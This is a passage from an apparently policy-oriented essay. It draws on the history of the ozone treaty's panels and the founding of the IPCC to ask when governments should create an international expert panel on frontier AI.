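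The other option is to build a looser institution. Ho and colleagues suggest that the pace of AI may call for advisory panels that are "less institutionalized and politically authoritative". The UN already has a body somewhat like this for the oceans, the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection. UN agencies created it without the General Assembly, and its 15 to 20 experts can convene quickly on a new threat such as ocean plastics. The drawback, according to Velasco and colleagues, is that its recommendations must pass through several agencies.

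A looser group would not have to seek consensus. Resources' *The Cooke Method a Route to More Reliable Expert Advice* (2010) reports that the risk consultant Willy Aspinall thinks forcing a consensus about something like a volcanic eruption can be counterproductive. He recommends expert elicitation, which puts numbers on the experts' uncertainty so that officials can take it into account.

Governments can easily change or close such a group because few of them have committed to its terms. They can also easily ignore it, though they can ignore a bigger assessment too. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the result.

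Starting with a looser body is easier to defend than strict waiting, and it is close to what some advocates of early action want. The two sides still disagree about when governments should make the body permanent and give themselves a veto over its text.

### What the older panels' records should show

If the sceptics are right, the records of early panels should contain clear cases of lock-in, in which delegates or authors defended outdated terms to avoid disruption. There should also be evidence that research money went to the topics a panel had named while topics that later proved important were underfunded, and that looser groups changed their terms sooner than intergovernmental panels on the same subject.

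The worry about independence predicts something else, that members who agreed in a panel's report went on disagreeing in their own papers.

The most important comparison for timing is between panels that governments founded before scientists agreed and panels they founded afterwards. If the later panels got stuck just as often, waiting would not have helped, and the more likely cause is that the panels are permanent or that governments can veto changes.

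## Ozone: a treaty and its panels, 1974 to 1992

UNEP set up its coordinating committee on the ozone layer in 1977, before anyone had measured any damage. Governments then signed a treaty against a whole family of industrial chemicals, mostly on the basis of a prediction. The treaty's own panels started work in late 1988, after scientists had largely agreed that the damage was real and on what was causing it.

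Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Nearly 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation (UV-B). More UV-B at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts and stunts some crops.

### A hypothesis and a research plan

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases then used in household refrigerators. They don't burn, aren't toxic and hardly react with anything. More than half of production eventually went into what UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) calls "lower-value" uses, such as spray cans, noisemakers and toys.

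In the early 1970s, scientists worried about the ozone layer because of supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Then in 1973 two researchers at the University of Michigan, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, theorised that chlorine could do the same. They were studying rocket emissions, and people thought there was very little free chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, in California, identified a large source of it. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, stresses that none of them had set out to condemn CFCs. Their hypothesis goes like this:

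1. CFCs don't break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere.
2. At about 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of step 4 unchanged and can start again at step 3. By one estimate, a single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

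Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Even if emissions stopped growing, concentrations would climb to between 10 and 30 times their level at the time. Any damage would therefore arrive late and continue long after production ended, which made it risky to wait for proof. But the calculation covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland noted that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles, a gap that later proved crucial.

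The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued a first statement on the threat to the ozone layer in 1975. In March 1977, representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted a 21-point research plan, according to the *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The text, reissued by UNEP as *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), records "a large measure of agreement" on model predictions that continuing CFC emissions were a matter of concern. It also mentions many gaps in the science and possible factors that nobody had yet recognised.

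The same plan asked UNEP to create the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which first met that November. Its members were the agencies and organisations carrying out the plan and countries with major research programmes. The committee mostly coordinated research, but it also produced short assessments, which a small group of scientists wrote in a week. In October 1981 it wrote one, UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981), for the officials who were about to start drafting a treaty. The committee told them that the "ultimate test" of the theory was whether anyone could detect a long-term change in ozone, which nobody had yet done.

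### The assessment of 1985

About twenty countries opened talks on a treaty in Stockholm in January 1982. In March 1985, twenty-one nations adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, monitoring and cooperation but not to any cuts. At that point, UNEP recalled in 1999, scientists could not distinguish any loss of ozone due to CFCs from natural variation. They predicted that losses would be substantial in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and that recovery would take decades or centuries.

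Governments already had plenty of reports to choose from. The US National Academy of Sciences published one every two years, and Britain's environment department and the European Commission each had its own. A government that disliked one report could presumably cite another. The negotiators lacked a single account that all of them would accept.

WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* came closest to providing it. Three American agencies, three international ones and a German ministry sponsored the work, and NASA coordinated it. According to the opening chapter, NOAA's *Introduction and Science Summary*, about 150 scientists from eleven countries produced the report. The organisers picked chapter chairs in the autumn of 1984. More than 30 small meetings followed between November and May, and in July 1985, 32 people spent a week in the Swiss Alps reviewing the drafts. The text, which filled three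 volumes and nearly 1,100 pages, went to the printers at the end of the year.

The organisers chose the participants for their expertise, and no government went through the text line by line, so this was not an intergovernmental panel. It wasn't very representative, since Brazil was the only developing country among the eleven and the Soviet Union was missing. But it was quick, taking a little over a year.

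The assessment also widened the scope of the problem. Scientists had first studied pollutants one at a time, starting with aircraft exhaust and then CFCs. By 1985 they had good evidence that CFCs, methane and nitrous oxide were all increasing at once, and they insisted on considering the effects together, including those on climate. The early focus on single pollutants had therefore changed before it could be written into any treaty.

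### How the models missed the ozone hole

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was collapsing every spring, which nobody had predicted. Benedick puts the loss at about 40% compared with the 1960s. Until then, according to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, scientists had expected the first signs of depletion at a height of around 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone. They thought total ozone would fall by only about 1% a decade.

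Part of the trouble was that people often accepted results for one latitude as global by default. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that recent assessments had relied on models of a single column of air at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo.

The chemistry in the models behind the Montreal Protocol was also incomplete. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) confirms that they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar stratosphere. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds such as hydrogen chloride, which do not destroy ozone. Thin clouds form there in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and the reactions on their particles turn this chlorine into forms that sunlight easily splits. Ozone destruction begins when the sun returns in spring.

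Past measurements were not a reliable guide to future ozone loss either, because ozone's response to chlorine had a threshold. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Ozone collapsed when chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion.

This was a framing error. For a decade the field had treated ozone loss as the result of reactions between gases. In the 1985 assessment, the chemists reported that nobody had identified a significant new ozone-destroying cycle since the previous report. But they also discussed reactions on surfaces and urged colleagues to keep looking for "possible missing chemistry", so they knew roughly where the gaps in their knowledge were. No treaty panel existed yet, so a panel could not have caused the error, and waiting longer to found one would not have prevented it.

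### Did the satellites throw the evidence away?

Benedick told the Senate that American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings far below the models' predictions. NASA's scientists have denied this for decades. If it were true, it would be an example of early assumptions blinding scientists to new evidence.

In 1990 Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, wrote to the German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim to explain what had happened. Pukelsheim had heard that modern statistical methods were to blame, and he printed the letter in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone overhead) as possibly wrong, since nobody had reliably reported a value that low before 1983, but it never discarded data.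 In mid-1984, when the team processed the readings from October 1983, the number of flags jumped.

The team suspected the instrument and looked for a ground station to check it against. The only one available, at the South Pole, had reported a normal 300 units, but its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. According to Bhartia and McPeters, new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in Prague, five months before the British paper appeared. McPeters traces the myth to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

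These are NASA scientists defending NASA, but the conference summary supports them. The popular version is partly right, because expectations did shape the software. It estimated ozone by comparing readings with 21 standard profiles, none below 200 units, so it couldn't reliably estimate much lower values. RealClimate (2017), a blog on climate science, describes the lack of a very low profile as "inherently limiting". But McPeters blames the delay largely on the faulty ground station.

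Poor communication also played a part. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to NASA to ask whether its satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and nobody had processed the data yet. Halley Bay also didn't send its measurements to the Canadian archive that NASA used for checking. The first item in the 1977 plan had been a better system for monitoring ozone worldwide and reporting the results promptly. Six years later, important readings were not reaching the people who needed them, which reflects poorly on UNEP's early coordination.

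### Montreal, and the two things Benedick said

Formal negotiations on cuts opened in December 1986. Benedick led the American side, which wanted strong controls. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted. In Benedick's account, the European position relied largely on data and arguments from a few chemical companies, and the Americans once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Some officials in Washington also opposed a strong treaty and suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. In the summer of 1987, Benedick also proposed an international panel on climate.

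Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), industrialised countries had to freeze production and use of the five main CFCs, then halve both by 2000. The freeze also covered three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

Writers disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. IISD, a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations, says the discovery spurred governments on. Bhartia and McPeters think it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it helped people to accept the treaty afterwards. UNEP's governing council set a timetable for a protocol in May 1985, the same month the British paper came out, so talks would probably have taken place without the hole. It is much harder to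 know whether governments would have agreed to halve production without the satellite images, which the *New York Times* published that November.

In his testimony, Benedick says that the case for controls "rested on unproven scientific theories", and a few pages later that international scientific consensus was "essential". These claims seem contradictory, but by consensus he means that governments had accepted a common body of data and analysis. Delegates who disagreed bitterly about cuts could still work from the same measurements and models. They agreed on what the evidence was and that it pointed to a serious possible hazard, though scientists had not agreed on much else.

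| Claim | March 1977 | September 1987 | Mid-1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs could deplete the ozone layer | Broad agreement that this was a concern | Accepted as the basis for a treaty | Accepted |
| They have already done so | No evidence | A hole over Antarctica, cause in dispute; no clear loss elsewhere | Yes over Antarctica; a decline in northern winters with no known natural cause |
| How large the loss will be | Very uncertain | Predictions changed with each refinement of the models | Possibly larger than the models had predicted |
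| What to do | More research | Halve the main CFCs, after a long dispute | Phase-out technically feasible; governments still to decide |

The evidence was less favourable to the treaty than people tend to remember. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. The available measurements showed UV-B falling. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly because it didn't fit the theory.

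Benedick had an interest in describing the evidence as thin, because that made the treaty look bolder. But UNEP described the treaty's scientific basis in much the same way in 1989, as a theoretical prediction of what would happen if emissions kept growing.

A government can act on this kind of agreement if its own standard of proof allows it. The US Congress had set a low standard in 1977, when it authorised regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare. Officials needed a credible prediction but could act before any damage was measured. Governments that demanded proof could reasonably conclude that the same 1,100 pages didn't contain it.

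### The review clause

The evidence changed almost immediately. While delegates in Montreal were negotiating the final compromises, scientists were flying a converted spy plane and a DC-8 into the ozone hole. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined the existing measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. It also attributed the hole to CFCs and halons. The models behind the treaty had not predicted the hole or the extent of the losses elsewhere.

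The treaty was also too weak to achieve what people wanted, as a rough calculation shows. According to the 1985 assessment, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, one of the most common CFCs, was growing by about 5% a year, and the gas stayed there for about 75 years. So roughly 1/75 of it, or 1.3%, disappeared each year, and emissions must have been adding about 6.3%. Halving emissions would have reduced the addition to about 3.2%, so the total would still have grown by nearly 2% a year at first. Stopping the growth would have taken a cut of about 80%.

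The negotiators had planned for the possibility that the controls would be wrong. Article 6 of the protocol required governments to reassess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Governments had to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, and the panels had a year to report. Because the treaty already set the schedule, nobody had to win an argument about whether to reopen it.

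At a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, more than two months before the treaty took effect, a working group of governments set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties approved the arrangement the following May. The science panel's first report involved 136 scientists from 25 countries, a much wider range than in 1985.

UNEP combined the four reports into one document for the parties in the summer of 1989. Even if every country complied with the 1987 terms, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century. UNEP set out one of the few options governments had for restoring the Antarctic ozone layer, which was to phase out CFCs and halons completely, along with two solvents the treaty didn't cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The economists could not put a figure on the benefits of protecting the ozone layer,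 but they had no doubt that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005. Over the next two years the panels reported ozone losses in both hemispheres, in spring and summer as well as winter, and found that industry could virtually stop using CFCs by 1995 to 1997. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments brought the dates forward and added the pesticide methyl bromide. They also set limits on HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes, which harm ozone less. The Copenhagen terms were the first under which scientists could project that chlorine would peak. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1994.

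UNEP's 1999 history sets the panels' findings beside the governments' decisions, and the two match closely. But several of its editors had chaired the panels, and the match doesn't prove that the findings caused the decisions, since public alarm about the ozone hole was pushing governments the same way. The clause clearly did give governments fresh evidence when they had to decide.

The advice also went to the parties "unedited and uncensored for political convenience", as *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) stresses. The scientists settled the wording of the science panel's summary themselves at a week-long review, and governments bargained over the controls later.

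Every revision up to 1992 made the controls stricter, so we can't tell from this record whether governments would have relaxed them as readily if the danger had turned out to be smaller. A later episode hints that they might not have. In 1997 governments agreed to speed up the phase-out of methyl bromide, and in 1998 the science panel cut its estimate of the chemical's power to destroy ozone by a third. The phase-out stayed in place, though even the lower estimate was a good reason to control the chemical.

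### What the engineers added

In 1979, two American studies estimated how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25%, whatever the price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Ten years later, the treaty's technology panel found that the world could cut its use of the five main CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000.

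Some of that difference must reflect a decade of new technology, but Edward Parson, a policy scholar who has studied the ozone treaty, thinks the main reason was who took part. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that the people who know whether a factory can do without a chemical mostly work for the companies that use it. In 1979 those companies had no reason to help. The studies ended up reinforcing the industry's claim that cuts would be difficult and costly, and nobody outside the industry had the technical authority to rebut it.

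The organisers of the technology panel therefore recruited mostly from companies that used the chemicals. They set up separate teams for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. They excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators didn't trust them after years of obstruction.

Electronics shows why the detail mattered. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, and such uses accounted for about 16% of world consumption of the controlled CFCs. The panel found a range of partial replacements but no single complete one. They included water, other solvents and processes that needed no cleaning, and the panel concluded that together they could end the use of CFC-113 by 2000. AT&T, working with a small company in Florida, announced a substitute derived from citrus fruit. An atmospheric chemist would have been unlikely to find all this in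 the scientific literature.

According to Parson, firms lent their best engineers to a panel that might recommend tighter rules because the treaty had already required a 50% cut, so they needed alternatives anyway. On the panel, their engineers could work on the problem with experts from other companies, protected from antitrust law, and learn where the market was heading. To keep them honest, the organisers put people with similar expertise but different commercial interests on the same team, so anyone who exaggerated a product's merits would face a competitor who knew better. The engineers also persuaded others in their industries to switch, so the panel changed what it was assessing.

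Industry participation in the panels didn't always work. Companies that believed they could still block further controls sent weaker experts, and the reports were poor. Experts also withheld information when a judgment could determine whether their own firm succeeded or failed.

Benedick calls science the indispensable element in the treaty's success. Parson gives more of the credit to what happened after 1987, when controls, assessments and new technology reinforced one another. Both accounts can be right if governments acted because of the science and could go much further than they had planned because of the engineering. But Parson's account implies that some kinds of assessment can be done too early. The technology studies of 1979 got poor answers because companies had no reason yet to give good ones.

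### Assessment before the treaty, panels after it

Ho and colleagues named the ozone panel as one of the models for their Commission on Frontier AI. The treaty's panels are a poor precedent for founding a panel before consensus, because they came after the treaty and after the Ozone Trends Panel had settled the main dispute about the cause. They helped governments tighten existing rules. Unlike a panel without a treaty, they also had a fixed date for the next decision and companies that needed the answers.

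The better precedent is the assessment work before 1987. UNEP's committee started when scientists agreed only that CFCs might be dangerous, and the big 1985 assessment began before anyone had published the discovery of the ozone hole. If governments had waited for measured damage before organising any international review, they would have started in 1985 at the earliest and might have negotiated without a common account of the science. This supports the case for early assessment. But these early bodies were committees and temporary teams of scientists, and governments could not veto their findings. That is close to the looser arrangement many sceptics prefer.

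The early committee also deserves only modest credit for the agreement that existed. Scientists already agreed that CFCs were a concern when they met in Washington in March 1977, eight months before the committee's first session. The common body of evidence that Benedick valued came mainly from the 1985 assessment, which NASA coordinated using years of nationally funded research.

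## Climate: how the IPCC was founded, 1979 to 1990

When governments founded the IPCC in 1988, scientists had broadly agreed for almost ten years that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. They still disagreed about how much and how soon, and nobody could show that the warming had started. Governments also founded the IPCC before there was any climate treaty, whereas they set up the ozone panels after the ozone treaty. The IPCC is therefore a better test of founding a panel early than the ozone panels are, although governments also gave themselves far more say in it than they had in the ozone assessments.

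### What scientists agreed on before 1988

In July 1979, at the request of the White House science office, nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the group. They didn't try to forecast how much fuel people would burn, and asked only how well anyone could predict the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979), in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, reasoned roughly like this:

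1. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, a figure they trusted to within 25%.
2. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat and adds to the warming.
3. Other effects, such as more low cloud, could reduce the warming, but they knew of none strong enough to cancel it.
4. The surface would therefore eventually warm by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

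They could not predict changes in particular regions. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, so people might get no warning until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the US academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Bengio's report named this problem the "evidence dilemma" 46 years later.

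UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a federation of scientific bodies, then held three meetings on the subject in Villach, Austria. At the first, in 1980, the participants called for urgent research but thought it was too early to plan how to manage carbon dioxide. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who was there, told the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, that this was when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". The second meeting, in 1983, brought biologists together with climate modellers and hardly changed the main estimates.

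At the third and most famous meeting, in October 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries and the three sponsoring organisations concluded that, some time before 2050, "a rise of global mean temperature could occur" that was greater than any in human history. This wording comes from *Villach Konferenz*, an entry in the records of the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), the most detailed account of the panel's origins, has "would" instead of "could", which makes the scientists sound surer than they were. The participants also wanted scientists and policymakers to start working together, and suggested that the sponsors consider a global treaty if necessary.

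Much of the excitement was about gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and CFCs. A background report for the meeting estimated that together they would add about half as much warming as carbon dioxide, or a third of the total. Carbon dioxide would then have to supply only two thirds of the warming from a doubling. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so by a rough calculation carbon dioxide would have to reach only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times its pre-industrial level. That is roughly 445 parts per million, compared with 560 for a full doubling. The 1983 meeting had projected 440 for 2025. The participants therefore said that the equivalent of a doubling could come as early as 2030, within the lifetimes of many of them.

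The American Institute of Physics history *International Cooperation* (2026) calls the meeting a "historic turning point" that produced a firm consensus. But Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared its findings with earlier assessments and found little change in the science. The estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had stayed at about 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the US academy had already argued in 1983 that the other gases mattered. Charney's group had also already given 2030 as the date of doubling, for carbon dioxide alone, assuming fossil fuel use would grow by 4% a year. By 1985 forecasters expected carbon dioxide to rise more slowly, but including the other gases brought the date back to about 2030.

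Franz thinks the participants drew bolder conclusions from much the same findings. They attended as individuals and didn't have to defend a national policy. Many were engineers or biologists who hadn't worked on climate before and were alarmed by what they heard. The ozone treaty signed in Vienna that March also made another treaty look possible. In 1983 the US academy had listed the ozone layer among the problems on which even modest international progress took decades. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had urged Congress in 1984 to show "caution not panic", said at Villach that he had changed his mind and wanted work on a climate treaty to begin. He cited the ozone agreement as a sign of how attitudes had changed.

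Franz's argument is stronger because she compares the actual estimates. But the steadiness of those estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since the assessments weren't independent. Bert Bolin, for example, was a member of Charney's group, attended the 1980 meeting and directed the background report for 1985.

People outside the field could see what scientists had and hadn't agreed on. The oil company Shell (1988) wrote of "reasonable scientific agreement" that more greenhouse gases would cause warming. It found that there was no consensus on how much warming to expect and that the effects were not very well understood.

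### The Advisory Group: from findings to targets

The Villach participants had asked for a small task force, and in July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each sponsor nominated two experts, for a total of six, but *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (Potter, 1986) lists seven. The group was to review the research every two years and periodically assess how fast the gases were building up. At its first meeting, it also suggested two remedies, saving energy and replacing CFCs.

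Bolin, a member, told Agrawala that the group "had no money and no muscle". It didn't have to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of those organisations. The group also had too few members to speak credibly for all the fields that climate change involves.

Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a private foundation. With Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and the ecologist George Woodwell, he organised two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. The participants wanted to give governments a standard to measure themselves against. They derived a maximum warming rate of 0.1°C per decade from how fast ecosystems could adapt, and in particular how fast some tree species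 could migrate as the climate shifted. They then calculated that staying below this limit could mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two thirds.

Agrawala objects to the middle step. Particular forests or coasts may have thresholds, but even ten years later there was little scientific basis for applying one threshold to the whole world. How much damage people should tolerate is also a value judgment, which scientists have no special qualification to make. And the targets didn't really come from the Advisory Group, because many of its members were too busy to have much influence on the workshops run under its name.

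In June 1988, a conference in Toronto with 341 delegates from 46 countries went further and called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. According to Agrawala, a small group of energy experts came up with the figure. By 2005, emissions had risen by more than a third, as AIP notes. The targets attracted attention, but together with the Advisory Group's private funding and links to campaigners, they made it easy for governments to call the group partisan. The Advisory Group met for the last time in 1990.

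### The American compromise

Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, wanted to repeat his success with the ozone treaty. After the 1985 meeting he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge American action. An inter-agency board discussed the letter in 1986, and the agencies disagreed:

- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report as a basis for a treaty because government officials hadn't prepared it. Agrawala suspects some rivalry, since the department had its own assessment under way and had tried to promote it at Villach, with limited success.
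- The White House regarded the evidence as inconclusive and worried about the cost of acting on it.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first and resolve the disputed science.

US officials settled on recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This would bring Department of Energy officials into the process, give the White House time, and give the EPA and the State Department a step towards a treaty.

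Some American officials probably also hoped for more control, according to Skodvin, especially where the discussion might turn to cutting emissions. Washington also didn't want Tolba to handle climate as he had handled ozone, partly because he had alienated American allies in Latin America during the ozone talks. AIP goes further, saying that the Reagan administration was the panel's main architect and that the rule requiring every government to agree to the wording was intended as "a recipe for paralysis".

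One of the organisers of the 1987 workshops, writing for the EDF, says the US government saw the IPCC as a way to stop activist scientists from controlling the agenda. He suspects that officials expected most scientists to take years to reach any conclusion and then express it badly. The workshops can't have prompted the American proposal, because WMO had already acted on it by June 1987, before they were held. At most, officials were reacting to the 1985 meeting and the Advisory Group.

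There is little evidence of a deliberate plan to paralyse the panel. Agrawala describes much of the design work as "still shrouded in mystery". *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995) credits an alliance between the EPA and the State Department with helping to establish the IPCC. Hecht and Tirpak were both EPA officials, and Hecht had worked on an early proposal for the panel, so they had reason to present their own side favourably. But their account is compatible with the claim of a deliberate plan, because people in Washington who wanted a treaty and people who wanted to delay one could both support the proposal.

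### From a resolution to three working groups

The Americans passed their idea to WMO, whose congress asked in May 1987 for "appropriate mechanisms" to develop the science of greenhouse gases. In early June, WMO's Executive Council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the magnitude, timing and impact of climate change, and UNEP's governing body soon agreed. ICSU stayed out. It was more interested in research than in policy, and, according to the International Science Council, the Villach scientists wanted research to stay independent of governments.

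The first session was still 17 months away. Officials in several American agencies drafted proposals, one of which drew on an intergovernmental panel that had overseen a large weather experiment in the 1970s. The United States never formally submitted the resulting proposal, partly because its representative at WMO opposed the idea. WMO sent governments a slightly altered version in March 1988 and asked whether they wanted to join.

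The designers' biggest choice was to have the panel assess the impacts of climate change and the possible responses, as well as the physical science, where scientists could speak with the most authority. Agrawala gives two reasons for this. One was the principle that the first official assessment should look at the whole problem. The other, more accidental, was the influence of N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to WMO who helped draft the 1987 resolution. He had started his career on a broad US assessment of this kind in the early 1970s, and he urged his former colleagues to copy it.

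Just before the first session, Malta proposed at the UN General Assembly that the panel also consider legal measures and what a treaty might contain. For a while there was talk of five working groups, but when delegates met in November 1988, Tolba suggested three in his opening speech, and most delegations agreed. The sceptics' account of lock-in starts with founders dividing a problem into categories, and the IPCC's founders did this, guided by one official's earlier job and Tolba's speech. But the session left other things open, including how the panel's reports would be peer reviewed, which first came up in February 1989.

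Delegates elected Bolin as chair. Governments had agreed in advance that Britain would lead the working group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses.

Fred Bernthal, a US State Department official, chaired the responses group, which took on Malta's legal questions as well as reviewing research. Skodvin reports that the United States used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that nothing further was urgent. She also sees an advantage in the arrangement, because the group gave governments a place to negotiate over climate policy when they had no other. This may have acted as a "buffer" that protected the scientists from political pressure when the panel was new and vulnerable.

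The protection can't have been complete, because the science group used emission scenarios that the responses group had written. One scenario assumed that governments would do little or nothing to limit emissions, yet countries' own forecasts for carbon dioxide and methane added up to totals 10 to 20% higher. The scientists disclosed this gap in their summary, so readers could at least allow for it.

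### Bolin and Ripert on taking part

In the mid-1980s the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told Bolin he doubted another assessment would be worth the toll on the scientists writing it. Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated".

The American reaction to Villach suggests that he was right and that the distrust wasn't limited to poor countries. The United States had more climate expertise than any other country, and Americans had taken part in the meeting, but the US Department of Energy dismissed the report because officials hadn't written it. Opening the new panel to all governments only partly solved the problem. The IPCC acknowledged in 1990 that some governments could not take part in all three of its groups. It set up a special committee on the participation of developing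 countries.

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations that followed, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many government officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. He thought this was key to the signing of the climate convention in 1992.

Ripert was in a good position to judge, but he was recalling events five years later, and nobody seems to have compared officials who worked on the panel with officials who hadn't. The United States is a partial test because its government was sceptical but joined the panel and led a working group. It signed the convention but refused any binding targets, largely because of economic projections, according to Hecht and Tirpak. Taking part may have helped persuade the Americans to join the negotiations without changing their minds about policy.

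### The report of 1990

The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, 21 months after its first session. In its *Policymakers Summary*, the science group sorted its findings by how sure it was of them. The scientists were "certain" that human emissions were raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. Using models, they "predicted" that without controls the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C). They listed clouds, oceans and ice sheets among the things they understood poorly.

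The IPCC's scientists could offer only a judgment on whether human-caused warming had already appeared. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, broadly as the models predicted, but natural variations were about as large. The rise could be largely natural, or natural cooling could have hidden a larger human effect. The scientists thought "unequivocal detection" was unlikely "for a decade or more". Later IPCC reports were much firmer, but the consensus report that governments received in 1990 openly left the question unresolved.

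The scientists also calculated that keeping carbon dioxide and the other long-lived gases at their current concentrations would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%, three times the Toronto target. They left governments to decide whether to pursue that goal. This made the figure harder to dismiss as activism, though it was more alarming than anything the activists had asked for at Toronto.

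A few months later, the Second World Climate Conference's *Final Conference Statement* said that a "clear scientific consensus" had emerged on the range of warming to expect, and called for a treaty despite the remaining uncertainties. Negotiations opened in early 1991, and 154 countries signed the treaty in June 1992. The workshop organiser writing for EDF thinks the US government must have been quite surprised by how clear the 1990 report was, and calls the treaty "in a sense" an unintended consequence of the IPCC.

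### What if governments had done something else?

Agrawala examines whether governments needed a panel like this at all. He first corrects the usual account, given by Oppenheimer in 1989, that the Bellagio workshop led to the Toronto conference and Toronto led to the IPCC. American officials were discussing an intergovernmental assessment in 1986, and WMO's council asked for one before the workshops took place. The workshops, Toronto and the hot American summer of 1988 may have increased interest in the panel, but they played no part in the decision to create it.

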